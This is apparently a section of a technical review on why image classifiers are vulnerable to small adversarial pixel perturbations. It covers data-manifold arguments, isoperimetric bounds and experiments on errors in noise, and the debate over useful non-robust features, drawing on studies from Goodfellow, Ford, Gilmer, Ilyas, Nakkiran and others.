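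This may seem to contradict the digit experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, in which training on random changes gave almost no protection. The amount of noise probably explains much of the difference. In the digit experiment, the random changes were as large as the attack. In the curve experiment, the noise had a typical L2 length of

$$0.08 \times \sqrt{3600} = 4.8,$$

which is 32 times the length of the attack. Along any single direction, noise of this kind typically moves an image by 0.08, or about half the length of the attack. The network thus had practice against moves of roughly the attack's size in every direction.

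The comparison with a balloon is less apt because, in 3,600 dimensions, nearly all of the noisy training images lie about 4.8 away from the clean ones, and practically none lie as close as 0.15. The network therefore still had to generalize from very noisy images to slightly altered ones. The attack also remained much more effective than random noise of the same length. Kindermans and Staats split the remaining attacks into a part along the manifold and a part away from it. Although these attacks looked meaningful, most of their effect came from the part away from the manifold.

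The protection may also weaken as images grow. With curves of 120 by 120 pixels, the network without noise training did better on unaltered images (99.59%) and under the on-manifold attack (98.62%), but was more vulnerable to pixel attacks. Noise training again helped, giving 96.50% accuracy under an attack of length 0.15. But when an image has four times as many pixels, the same change per pixel produces an attack twice as long. At length 0.30, accuracy was 88.52%, below the 92.84% for the smaller images. Kindermans and Staats do not expect the method to scale indefinitely, because the volume around the manifold grows exponentially with the size of the attack.

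### How much of image space a network assigns to each class

The experiments with letters and curves show that pixel attacks move images off the manifold, but do not explain why such a small change is always enough to produce a wrong answer. Salvatore and colleagues propose that the region a network assigns to each class takes up nearly all of image space, so every image lies near the region of every class.

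To explore the region for the class "cat", they start with static, an image whose 3,072 numbers are each chosen at random between 0 and 1. They then change the image step by step in the direction that raises the network's probability for "cat", resetting any number that leaves that range. They stop when the probability exceeds 90% and start again with new static, collecting up to a million images per class. For an ordinary network, the resulting images still look like static to a person.

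They estimate the dimension of these collections in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the images along their principal directions:

$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If the images vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is exactly $k$. The other method compares each image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors, and gives only a lower bound on a collection's dimension when that dimension is very high. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 and for images of the same size in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text.

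| Collection of images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbor estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one class | About 10 | About 20 |
| Images an ordinary network confidently assigns to one class | About 3,060 | At least 500 |
| Images CLIP matches closely to "a photo of a cat" | 2,650 | At least 412 |
| Images the most robust networks confidently assign to one class | About 250 | About 150 |

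The gap is even larger at higher resolution. The participation ratio for an ordinary ImageNet network exceeded 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images of a class. CLIP gave similarly high values for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a meaningless string of letters.

Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to connect dimension with closeness. They replace a class region with a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid at a random place in a space of $D$ dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to this ellipsoid is approximately

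$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the dimensions in which the ellipsoid has no width. In each of them, the ellipsoid cannot extend toward the image, and the expected squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is 1/6. The second term is the distance that remains if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the image in its own dimensions.

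For images the size of CIFAR-10's, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions. Two random images have an expected squared distance of 512. The model reproduces the trend, but not the tiny size of real attacks. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, while changing every pixel value by 8/255 moves an image only 1.74.

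### The test on 18 networks

If high-dimensional class regions make networks vulnerable, more robust networks should have class regions of lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to more than 70%. The dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, although nobody had trained these networks to reduce it. As the dimension fell, the average squared distance from random static to a class region rose from nearly zero to about 600. Distances from natural images also rose but were slightly shorter. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

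In the most robust networks, some of the finished images did not look like static. In one such network, with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, the procedure produced recognizable horses, dogs and deer, and the participation ratios for these classes were between 80 and 140. In a network with a robust accuracy of 43.21%, no class produced a recognizable image, and the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016.

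These figures are participation ratios, which measure how evenly the images spread over the 3,072 input dimensions. They do not measure dimension in the strict sense. A network's confidence changes continuously with its input, so an image with 95% confidence stays above 90% after a small enough change in any direction. Every region of images above 90% confidence therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, even in a robust network.

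The participation ratio also depends on where the search starts. A million images of pure static would have a ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the 3,060 found for the ordinary network. The ordinary network evidently becomes confident that an image shows a cat after a change too small to affect the statistics of the static. The high participation ratio and the short distance therefore largely reflect the same fact, and the correlation between them across the 18 networks is partly a result of the procedure. The recognizable animals are stronger evidence that robust networks differ in a deeper way, because the procedure only raises the network's confidence and does nothing else to make an image look natural.

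Salvatore and colleagues agree that pixel attacks usually move images off the data manifold, but they do not think this fully explains why the attacks work. They attribute the attacks' success to the shape of the network's class regions, which contain vast numbers of images that no person would assign to those classes.

### The unknown manifold of photographs

It is much harder to say whether a photograph is on the manifold than whether a computer-drawn letter is. Kindermans and Staats point out that different lenses distort pictures differently and that compression leaves traces in image files. If the manifold contains only perfectly clean photographs, most real ones lie slightly off it, yet networks usually classify them correctly. If it also includes photographs with some noise and compression, its edge becomes hard to define, and some attacked images might fall inside.

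Researchers can approximate the manifold with a generative model, which learns to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic image. Stutz and colleagues did this for handwritten characters, clothes and faces, and for the FONTS letters, whose true manifold they knew. Their models produced many convincing images but some malformed ones. On clothes and faces, on-manifold attacks produced images that differed visibly from real ones, so those attacks had not stayed entirely on the true manifold.

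Stutz and colleagues mostly learned a separate manifold for each class, so an attack along one was unlikely to change an image's true class. When they learned a single manifold for all classes, an attack could turn a handwritten digit into a different digit, and a network that then changed its answer was correct. Training on these images with their original labels slightly increased the test error on both letters and digits.

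Imperfect models of the manifold may also explain some conflicting results. In other experiments with approximate manifolds of real images, attacks along the manifold succeeded more often than attacks that left it, the opposite of what Kindermans and Staats found with curves. An attack along a flawed approximation can leave the true manifold unnoticed. Defenses that used generative models to keep inputs on the manifold also failed against attackers. Kindermans and Staats attribute these failures to the difficulty of learning an accurate manifold and consider the underlying idea sound.

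### Errors on the manifold

Even knowing exactly where the manifold lies would not always be enough to separate attacks from ordinary errors. Goodfellow's apple and the photographs in ImageNet-A lie on the manifold, yet they count as adversarial examples under the attacker-based definition. And a faulty camera sensor can produce an image far from any normal photograph without anyone intending harm. An image's position relative to the data can at most distinguish typical pixel attacks from typical ordinary errors.

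On-manifold attacks also had some success in both studies with a known manifold, and in an earlier artificial task called adversarial spheres, whose data lie on spheres in a high-dimensional space. How serious these errors are depends partly on how the classes meet. Stutz and colleagues assumed that each class has its own separate manifold. Kindermans and Staats object that this is often false, since a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 7 can be indistinguishable. If the classes never meet, the manifold contains no true boundary between them, so nobody can measure whether an error is on a borderline case.

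For the curves, where the classes do meet, most of the on-manifold errors could be explained by how hard the images were to classify. But Kindermans and Staats acknowledge that some attacked curves were still misclassified even though they lay relatively far from the true boundary. They leave open whether this is because networks use patterns that people overlook.

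## The view that adversarial examples are ordinary errors found by search

If a network misclassifies some images with heavy random noise added, then misclassified images occupy part of the space around each clean image. Ford and colleagues argue that small-perturbation adversarial examples are just the points in that part closest to the clean image, which random noise seldom reaches but a gradient search easily finds. Errors on noisy images are ordinary errors, because nobody chooses the noise to mislead the network. On this view, adversarial examples belong to the same set of errors and differ only in how they are found.

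### The half-space argument

Suppose we add Gaussian noise to a clean image $x_0$ that the network classifies correctly, changing each pixel value by an independent random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. Assume that the noise doesn't change the true label and that the network is linear. The error set, where the network gives wrong answers, is then the half-space on the far side of a flat boundary. Let $d$ be the L2 distance from $x_0$ to this boundary.

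Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. However many dimensions the image has, that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$. The network errs when this number exceeds $d$, so its error rate in noise is

$$\mu = P(\sigma Z > d) = \Phi(-d/\sigma),$$

where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian number and $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that $Z$ falls below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

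$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

In an example from Ford and colleagues, the network has an error rate of 1% under Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$. A standard Gaussian number falls below −2.33 one time in a hundred, so the nearest error is about $0.1 \times 2.33 = 0.23$ from the clean image. Noise in $n$ dimensions has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which is 5.54 for CIFAR-10 images, so the noisy images are typically about 24 times farther away than the nearest error. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a typical length of only 0.17, and the nearest error would be farther away than most noisy points. If $\sigma$ and the error rate stay fixed, adding dimensions increases the typical length of the noise without changing the distance to the nearest error.

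The reasoning is similar to the earlier comparison between aligned and random changes, but it starts from an error rate that anyone can measure and does not require knowing the weights.

### How well real networks fit

Ford and colleagues tested the linear prediction on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, which have curved boundaries. For each test image, they found the noise level $\sigma$ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used a gradient attack to search for the nearest error, at distance $d$. A flat boundary would give $d = 2.33\sigma$, and most images lay close to this prediction. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed from it the most, with errors farther away than predicted. Adversarial examples are about as close as we should expect, given how often these networks err in noise.

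For a photograph of a panda, modeling the error region as a half-space roughly fits the result of one attack but may not fit another. With noise of $\sigma = 0.08$, an ImageNet network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". A half-space with that error rate would begin 0.246 from the photograph, and an attack targeting the poodle label succeeded at 0.189. But an attack allowed to produce any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, with the label "indri" (a lemur). A half-space that close would contain about 38% of the noisy copies. Either the network labeled a large share of the noisy copies "indri", or the indri region is not shaped like a half-space.

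Ford and colleagues also drew two-dimensional slices through image space. In some slices, an error found with noise and an error found by attack lay in the same connected region, while in others the two had different labels. In one slice, a single connected region contained an unaltered test photograph and an altered copy of another photograph, both wrongly labeled "elephant". This supports the view more directly than the noise experiments do, because it links an attack to an error on a natural image, but it is a single example and the alteration was large in L2 distance.

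### Training against noise and against attacks

If errors on noisy images and errors close to clean images form one set, training that reduces one kind should also reduce the other. Ford and colleagues trained networks on images with Gaussian noise and compared them with the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Both kinds of training increased the noise level the networks could tolerate and the distance to the nearest error. Noise training increased the tolerated noise more, while adversarial training increased the distance more.

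The formula may explain why better accuracy in noise moves the nearest error so little farther away. At $\sigma = 0.1$, reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% increases the distance only from 0.23 to 0.31. To keep the nearest error more than 5 away at $\sigma = 0.6$, a network would need an error rate below $10^{-15}$. Networks trained on noisy images have far higher error rates. A CIFAR-10 network trained at $\sigma = 0.15$ classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

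Ford and colleagues also tested several published ImageNet defenses that other researchers had already broken. These defenses made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the errors, and none improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise. Testing on noisy images would have revealed that the defenses failed, and it is much easier than running a strong attack.

Handwritten digits are an exception. The digit network that Mądry and colleagues trained against small changes classified 78.2% of digits correctly in Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It appears to have learned to push each pixel value to black or white, which erases small changes but makes the network far from linear. A network can therefore become more resistant to attacks but less resistant to noise when its boundary is not close to flat. The relationship is also less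 simple for other corruptions, such as blur and fog.

### What the isoperimetric inequality guarantees

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends part of the argument to error sets of any shape. In the original isoperimetric problem, a circle has the shortest boundary of all shapes with a given area. The Gaussian version measures the size of a set by the probability that a noisy image lands in it. Among all error sets with the same probability, a half-space has the fewest noisy images close to it.

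Let $q$ be the distribution of noisy copies of $x_0$, and let $\mu$, less than one half, be the probability that a copy lands in the error set $E$. Then for every distance $\varepsilon$,

$$P_{x\sim q}\big[d(x,E)\leq\varepsilon\big] \;\geq\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

At $\varepsilon = -\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, the right side is $\Phi(0) = 1/2$. So for any network, at least half of the noisy copies lie within that distance of an error. With an error rate of 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$, the distance is again 0.23.

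However, the inequality does not guarantee that the clean image is close to an error. A network could classify every point within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image $x_0$ correctly and every point beyond that distance incorrectly. At $\sigma = 0.1$, about 1% of the noisy copies would land in the error set, and a typical noisy copy would be only about 0.16 from an error, but the clean image would be 5.71 from the nearest one. Only the measurements on real networks rule out this arrangement and show that errors lie close to clean images too.

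Ford and colleagues compared five networks with the limit set by the inequality, using 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. The distances from the noisy copies to the nearest errors were already close to the largest possible for the networks' error rates. These networks could become much more robust around noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

If the data source is simple enough, the argument can start from ordinary test error instead of error in noise. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) introduced the adversarial spheres task for this purpose. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network has to decide which sphere it is on.

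They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new points. They then ran an on-manifold attack, which kept each point on its own sphere and so preserved its true label. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

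The explanation is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, wherever one chooses to put the poles. In three dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the surface is a small patch around a pole. In 500 dimensions, such a cap extends almost to the equator, so it comes close to most points on the sphere. A cap is also the arrangement that keeps errors farthest from other points on average. For any network with error rate $\mu$ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

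$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

For a fixed error rate, the theorem's upper limit on the distance from a typical point to the nearest error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. With 500 dimensions and a 1% error rate, the limit is about 0.10, and doubling it would require an error rate below two in a million. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on various amounts of data. Whenever a network's error rate was high enough to measure, this distance was close to the limit.

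Adversarial examples disappear from this task if the error rate reaches exactly zero. A simpler network, whose hidden units square their inputs, learned a perfect boundary with unlimited training data. Trained on a million points, the same design made no errors on 20 million test points, but its boundary was wrong along most of the 500 axes, and a search could find errors. Random testing missed them because the wrong values nearly always canceled out in the total the network used to classify a point.

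Gilmer and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are not a special class of errors in this task. Most misclassified points, whatever their origin, are close to a correctly classified point, so no property of such a point could reveal tampering. Rozsa and colleagues' natural adversarial images are a similar case among real photographs.

### Later existence proofs

The spheres theorem depends on concentration of measure, the tendency of many high-dimensional distributions to lie almost entirely close to any set that contains a fair share of them. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) applies the idea to the unit cube, which contains every image with values between 0 and 1. Suppose that a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to some class. In the version of the theorem given by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in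 the Emergence and Targeted Control*, the share of that class's images that the classifier already gets wrong, or that lie within L2 distance $\varepsilon$ of a different answer, is at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

where $U$ is the highest probability density of the class. If the class is spread evenly over the cube, $U$ is 1, and more than 99% of its images lie within a distance of 1. Opposite corners of the cube for CIFAR-10 images are about 55 apart.

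This theorem is weaker support for the view because it applies even to a perfect classifier. If a perfect classifier labels a neighboring image differently, the true label is different too, so the classifier has made no error. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish such proofs from others that assume a nonzero error rate and show that most inputs lie close to the error set. Only the second kind of proof derives adversarial examples from ordinary errors.

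Other proofs concern networks with random weights, as they are before training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extends these results to convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image. The proof works by rotating the input. Random weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so a random network is as likely to give a particular output for the rotated input as for the original. In the simplest case, the network's output is positive for half of all rotations and negative for the other half. An isoperimetric inequality for rotations then shows that nearly all rotated inputs lie close to both halves. The original input therefore almost certainly has a close neighbor with an output of the opposite sign.

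The distance to this neighbor is at most on the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the input's length, where $d$ is the number of values at each position. A color photograph has only three values per pixel, so the guarantee is informative only for inputs with many more values per position. Daniely gives no method for finding the neighbor, whereas some earlier proofs for fully connected random networks showed that a single gradient step is enough. Because a random network has not learned a task, the proof explains its sensitivity by geometry alone and not by a small rate of ordinary error.

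### Errors in noise are not test errors

For photographs, the argument starts from the error rate on noisy images, which a network's accuracy on clean images does not determine. *PixelDefend* (2017) demonstrates this with a classifier built for the purpose. The classifier assigns a random label to any image whose probability under a generative model falls below a threshold, and uses an ordinary CIFAR-10 network for the rest. Of 10,000 clean test images, 175 fall below the threshold, and 9,874 do after small random changes. The classifier would be about 90.6% accurate on the clean images and 11% accurate on the changed ones.

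Nobody would deploy such a classifier, but it shows that clean accuracy alone cannot explain why real networks do fairly well in noise, or why they do not do better. Ford and colleagues show that adversarial examples are unsurprising given the errors networks make in noise, but they do not explain why networks that do so well on clean photographs make those errors. Their account fits the finding that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, because the account requires only that the error rate in noise fall.

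Gilmer and colleagues found that their theorem does not carry over to handwritten digits either. They constructed a hypothetical error set, a half-space placed along the direction in which the digits vary most, that contains 1% of MNIST digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. A test error of about 1% therefore does not require errors to be as close to the digits as they are in practice, and a developer could increase the distance considerably without first reducing test error. Test errors and adversarial examples also differed in the curve experiments of Kindermans and Staats, where test errors clustered near the true class boundary while pixel attacks succeeded far from it as well.

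### Whether photographs resemble the toy data

The existence proofs assume that the data spread out over the available space. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) studies data that do not. It proves that if a classifier resists changes of up to $\varepsilon$ on nearly all inputs, then at least one class must have nearly all of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. Small regions alone do not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since two classes could occupy the same one. But if the regions are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist, because it can assign to each class its own region plus everything within $\varepsilon$ of it.

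The earlier theorems do not guarantee vulnerable images for such data, because packing a class into a tiny volume makes its density $U$ so large that the lower bound on the share of vulnerable images falls below zero. Pal and colleagues cite human vision as a reason to think that photographs can be classified robustly, but their theorem does not provide a way to train a robust classifier.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real images are packed this tightly. They used photographs of seeds, photographs of food and pictures from ten AI image generators, and shrank the images in each collection to several resolutions. In every class, the estimated volume fell at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda n}$. For the seeds, $\lambda$ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. Even with the lower value, the cube theorem is uninformative unless an attack changes pixel values by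 about half their full range, and the attacks in the study typically changed them by 1% or less.

The volume estimates are rough. At the highest resolution, each class had barely more images than dimensions, and most were altered copies of a few hundred originals. The estimates may therefore make the classes look more tightly packed than they are. But the gap is so wide that the theorem is unlikely to explain attacks on photographs.

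Attacks still became easier per pixel at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. From 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, this change fell about sixfold for food and more than twentyfold for the generated pictures. But the number of pixels grew 39-fold, so the total L2 length of the attacks increased by a factor of about 2.6 for food and 1.3 for the generated pictures. For evenly spread data, the theorem gives the same total length at every resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

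### Errors too rare to meet by chance

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, use nearly the same geometry as Ford and colleagues but emphasize how seldom random noise finds an error. If a flat boundary passes at distance $\varepsilon$ from an image, and the noise is drawn evenly from a ball of radius $\delta$ around it, the chance of an error is at most

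$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image and noise ten times as long as the shortest attack, the predicted error rate is about one in ten million. For noise 24 times as long, as in Ford and colleagues' example, it is about 3%, consistent with their error rate of 1%. The two results therefore agree, and noise reveals nearby errors only when it is many times longer than the attack.

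Sutton and colleagues trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart and found that a simple gradient attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image. When the changes were up to twice as large as the attack, at least one caused an error on only 0.17% of these images. This rose to 2.57% at five times the size and 40.57% at ten times. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 made errors on only 2.5% of vulnerable images at ten times the size.

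These figures are low, but the last two are far higher than they would be if the boundary were flat. In that case, 2,000 attempts at ten times the length should have found an error on only about 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 images. The attack searched in a single direction, so it probably missed closer errors, and the boundaries may also curve toward the images.

Sutton and colleagues also report that noise training greatly reduced accuracy without making the networks much less vulnerable, while Ford and colleagues saw a moderate improvement. The disagreement may come partly from what they measured. Sutton and colleagues counted an image as vulnerable if any attack up to a length of 5 succeeded, so moving the nearest error from a distance of 0.2 to a distance of 1 would not change the count.

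Some of these errors are too rare to be entirely ordinary. The spheres network misclassified points close to typical ones, but it would be expected to misclassify fewer than one in ten million random points. Adversarial examples for such a network matter almost only if somebody searches for them. Ford and colleagues' image networks, by contrast, often misclassify images with noise that a poor camera could produce.

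## The view that adversarial examples exploit genuine patterns in the data

Ford and colleagues leave open why networks that do so well on clean photographs make errors in noise. A possible answer is that networks rely partly on patterns that predict the label but are so faint that a small change can reverse them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attacks exploit such patterns. On this view, an attacker who gets a network to call a dog a frog has added faint evidence of a frog. People cannot see this evidence, but it reliably indicates frogs in ordinary photographs.

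### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. A network's activations are features in this sense, but so are functions that no network computes. The definitions assume two classes, with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and scale each feature $f$ to have a mean of zero and a variance of one over the data. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

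$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] > 0.$$

It is robust if it still points to the right label on average after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on unmodified inputs, but an attacker can reverse that relationship with a small change to the input. Ordinary training favors features only for how well they predict the label, so networks learn non-robust features along with robust ones. Adversarial training discourages non-robust features because it also penalizes the errors that an attacker can cause by reversing them.

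The effect of an attack is easy to calculate for a feature that adds up pixel values with fixed weights. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, splits its value under attack into two terms. For attacks of L2 length $\varepsilon$, they amount to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the images along the direction that the feature measures. Suppose that two features each start at 0.6 and that the attack has length 0.5. If $\sigma$ is 5 for the first feature, its value falls only to 0.5. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 for the second, its value falls to −4.4, so it now points strongly to the wrong label. Non-robust features of this simple type therefore lie along directions in which images hardly vary, which are also the directions that lead off the data manifold.

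When Goh looked for such features in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs, the directions with little variation were also poor predictors. But many weak predictors can add up to a good one. If 100 uncorrelated features each have a correlation of 0.05 with the label, their rescaled sum has a correlation of 0.5, and an attacker can still easily reverse it.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

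To show that real data contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and then perturbed each training image until the network assigned it to a chosen target class. They relabeled each image as its target class. The changes were too small for a person to notice, so a picture that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "frog". They trained a new network from scratch on this relabeled set and tested it on the unaltered test images with their correct labels.

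They chose the target classes in two ways. In one version, each image received a random target, so its visible content had almost no correlation with its new label. In the other, every image of a class received the same wrong target. If all the training dogs are labeled "frog", a network that learns what dogs look like will misclassify every dog in the test set as a frog.

The table shows accuracy on the original test images, including those from Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. Random guessing would give 10% or 11%, depending on the dataset.

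| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets as labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed wrong targets as labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The higher accuracies with random targets are weaker evidence than they appear. A perturbation toward "frog" can include a faint trace of something visible, such as a frog's color, and a network can learn from that trace because nothing else visible predicts the label. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by giving a linear classifier only ten provably robust features. After training on the images with random targets, it reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10, and a more complex classifier might have scored higher. With fixed targets, it reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% for fixed targets is the stronger result because visible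 patterns can only have lowered it.

Other researchers have repeated the experiment, with somewhat different numbers. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, obtained 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, used fixed targets and changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. The new network gave the correct label for 23.7% of test images and the wrong label that training had paired with their visible content for 40.4%. So networks learn from the faint patterns even when visible ones contradict them, but which patterns have more influence depends on the details of the attack. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports such patterns in biomedical images, so the phenomenon is not limited to everyday photographs.

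### Errors as a by-product of good generalization

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply to critics by contrasting two explanations of an attack. In the first, the network has put a large weight on a quantity irrelevant to natural images, perhaps because it overfitted its training data, and an attacker can change the output by altering that quantity. In the second, the attacker alters a quantity that helps the network classify natural images correctly.

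The relabeling experiment can distinguish these explanations. If the perturbations altered only irrelevant quantities, a new network trained on the perturbed images would learn to rely on those quantities and would do no better than chance on natural images. Since it does much better, the perturbations must contain information that also helps classify natural images.

Some adversarial errors are therefore a by-product of successful generalization. The pattern that makes the network misclassify a dog as a frog under attack also helps it recognize real frogs. Ilyas and colleagues add that ears or a tail are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern. They regard the vulnerability as a human phenomenon because people decide which changes to an image should not matter.

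Ford and colleagues propose that adversarial examples are the nearest members of an ordinary error set, in which case better generalization to noisy images should push them farther away. If adversarial examples instead exploit useful patterns, a network can improve on ordinary images by learning more of those patterns and remain just as vulnerable. Removing the patterns can also reduce accuracy, as adversarial training does. But this loss is not inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial data set for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, although ordinary training finds an accurate one that is easy to fool.

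Non-robust features may also cause ordinary errors. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features that mislead the ordinary networks. A faint pattern that usually indicates a frog can presumably appear in a photograph of something else, just as a misleading background can. A network that relies on the pattern can then make a mistake without an attack, through the same reliance that an attacker exploits.

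### Adversarial examples with nothing to learn from

Nakkiran showed that attacks can succeed without using these patterns. The usual attack changes the image by following the gradient toward the target class, and this is likely to add some real evidence for that class. For example, an attack meant to get a dog classified as a plane might make the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks on the same data and searched for changes that made the first network choose the target class while the other ten kept the correct label.

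With changes of up to 8/255, this attack fooled the first network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as the standard attack. But when Nakkiran trained another network that hadn't been used to find the examples, only 0.8% of them fooled it into choosing the target class, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. The relabeling experiment also failed with these examples. A network trained on them gave the correct label for 2.5% of test images, and for 75.9% it gave the label that the training set had paired with their visible content. The perturbations seem to have contained almost nothing that helped the network classify ordinary images.

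In a second demonstration, the data had no fragile patterns. Nakkiran generated pictures that were all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. With black at −1 and white at 1, a simple linear classifier can tell them apart even when each pixel changes by up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 such pictures was robust after one pass through the data. When training continued until it fitted even the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its classification of almost every test picture. The vulnerability in this case came from overfitting, which is also a standard cause of ordinary generalization failures.

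Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They had meant to claim only that fixing bugs would not remove all adversarial examples, not that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. Ilyas and colleagues make the same concession in their paper.

The formal definition of a non-robust feature is harder to defend. Nakkiran calls it vacuous because it gives every data set non-robust features. A robust feature can be made non-robust by changing its values only at points that no real image reaches. The new feature has the same value as the old one on every real image, so it is equally useful, but an attacker can move an image to one of the altered points. The new feature therefore counts as non-robust even if the data contain no fragile pattern.

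Goh found a related flaw. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature, even though only the robust part is useful. Engstrom and colleagues agree, but point out that such mixtures cannot explain the experiment with fixed targets. An attack would reverse only the useless part, and the new network would learn the wrong label from the robust part. The experiment therefore supports the existence of useful non-robust features, even though the definition describes them imperfectly.

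### How common the two mechanisms are

Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial example an "adversarial bug" if it does not work by adding or removing predictive patterns. To estimate how many attacks produce bugs, they train four more networks the same way as the attacked one, but starting from different random weights. Networks trained like this usually learn similar patterns, so an attack that changes a pattern in the image should change the other networks' predictions too.

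Let $\tilde f(x)$ be the average of the four networks' predicted probabilities for image $x$, and $x'$ the attacked copy of $x$. The score of an attack is

$$\frac{\text{JS}\big(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho},$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The divisor $\rho$ is the average distance between the predictions for two unaltered images, one from the original class and one from the target class. A score near 0 means that the other networks hardly react to the attack. A score of 1 means that they react as if someone had swapped the image for a real member of the target class.

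Ordinary image augmentation also separates the two groups. During training, developers often flip, crop and slightly rotate images and vary their colors, so that the network learns patterns that survive these changes. Crawford and colleagues applied the same random changes to attacked images. The target label survived in 95.1% of the examples from a standard attack but in only 3.9% of those made with Nakkiran's method, 85.7% of which went back to the original image's label. This suggests that an adversarial bug depends on a precise arrangement of pixels, while the evidence added by a standard attack survives a crop or a rotation much as a real object does.

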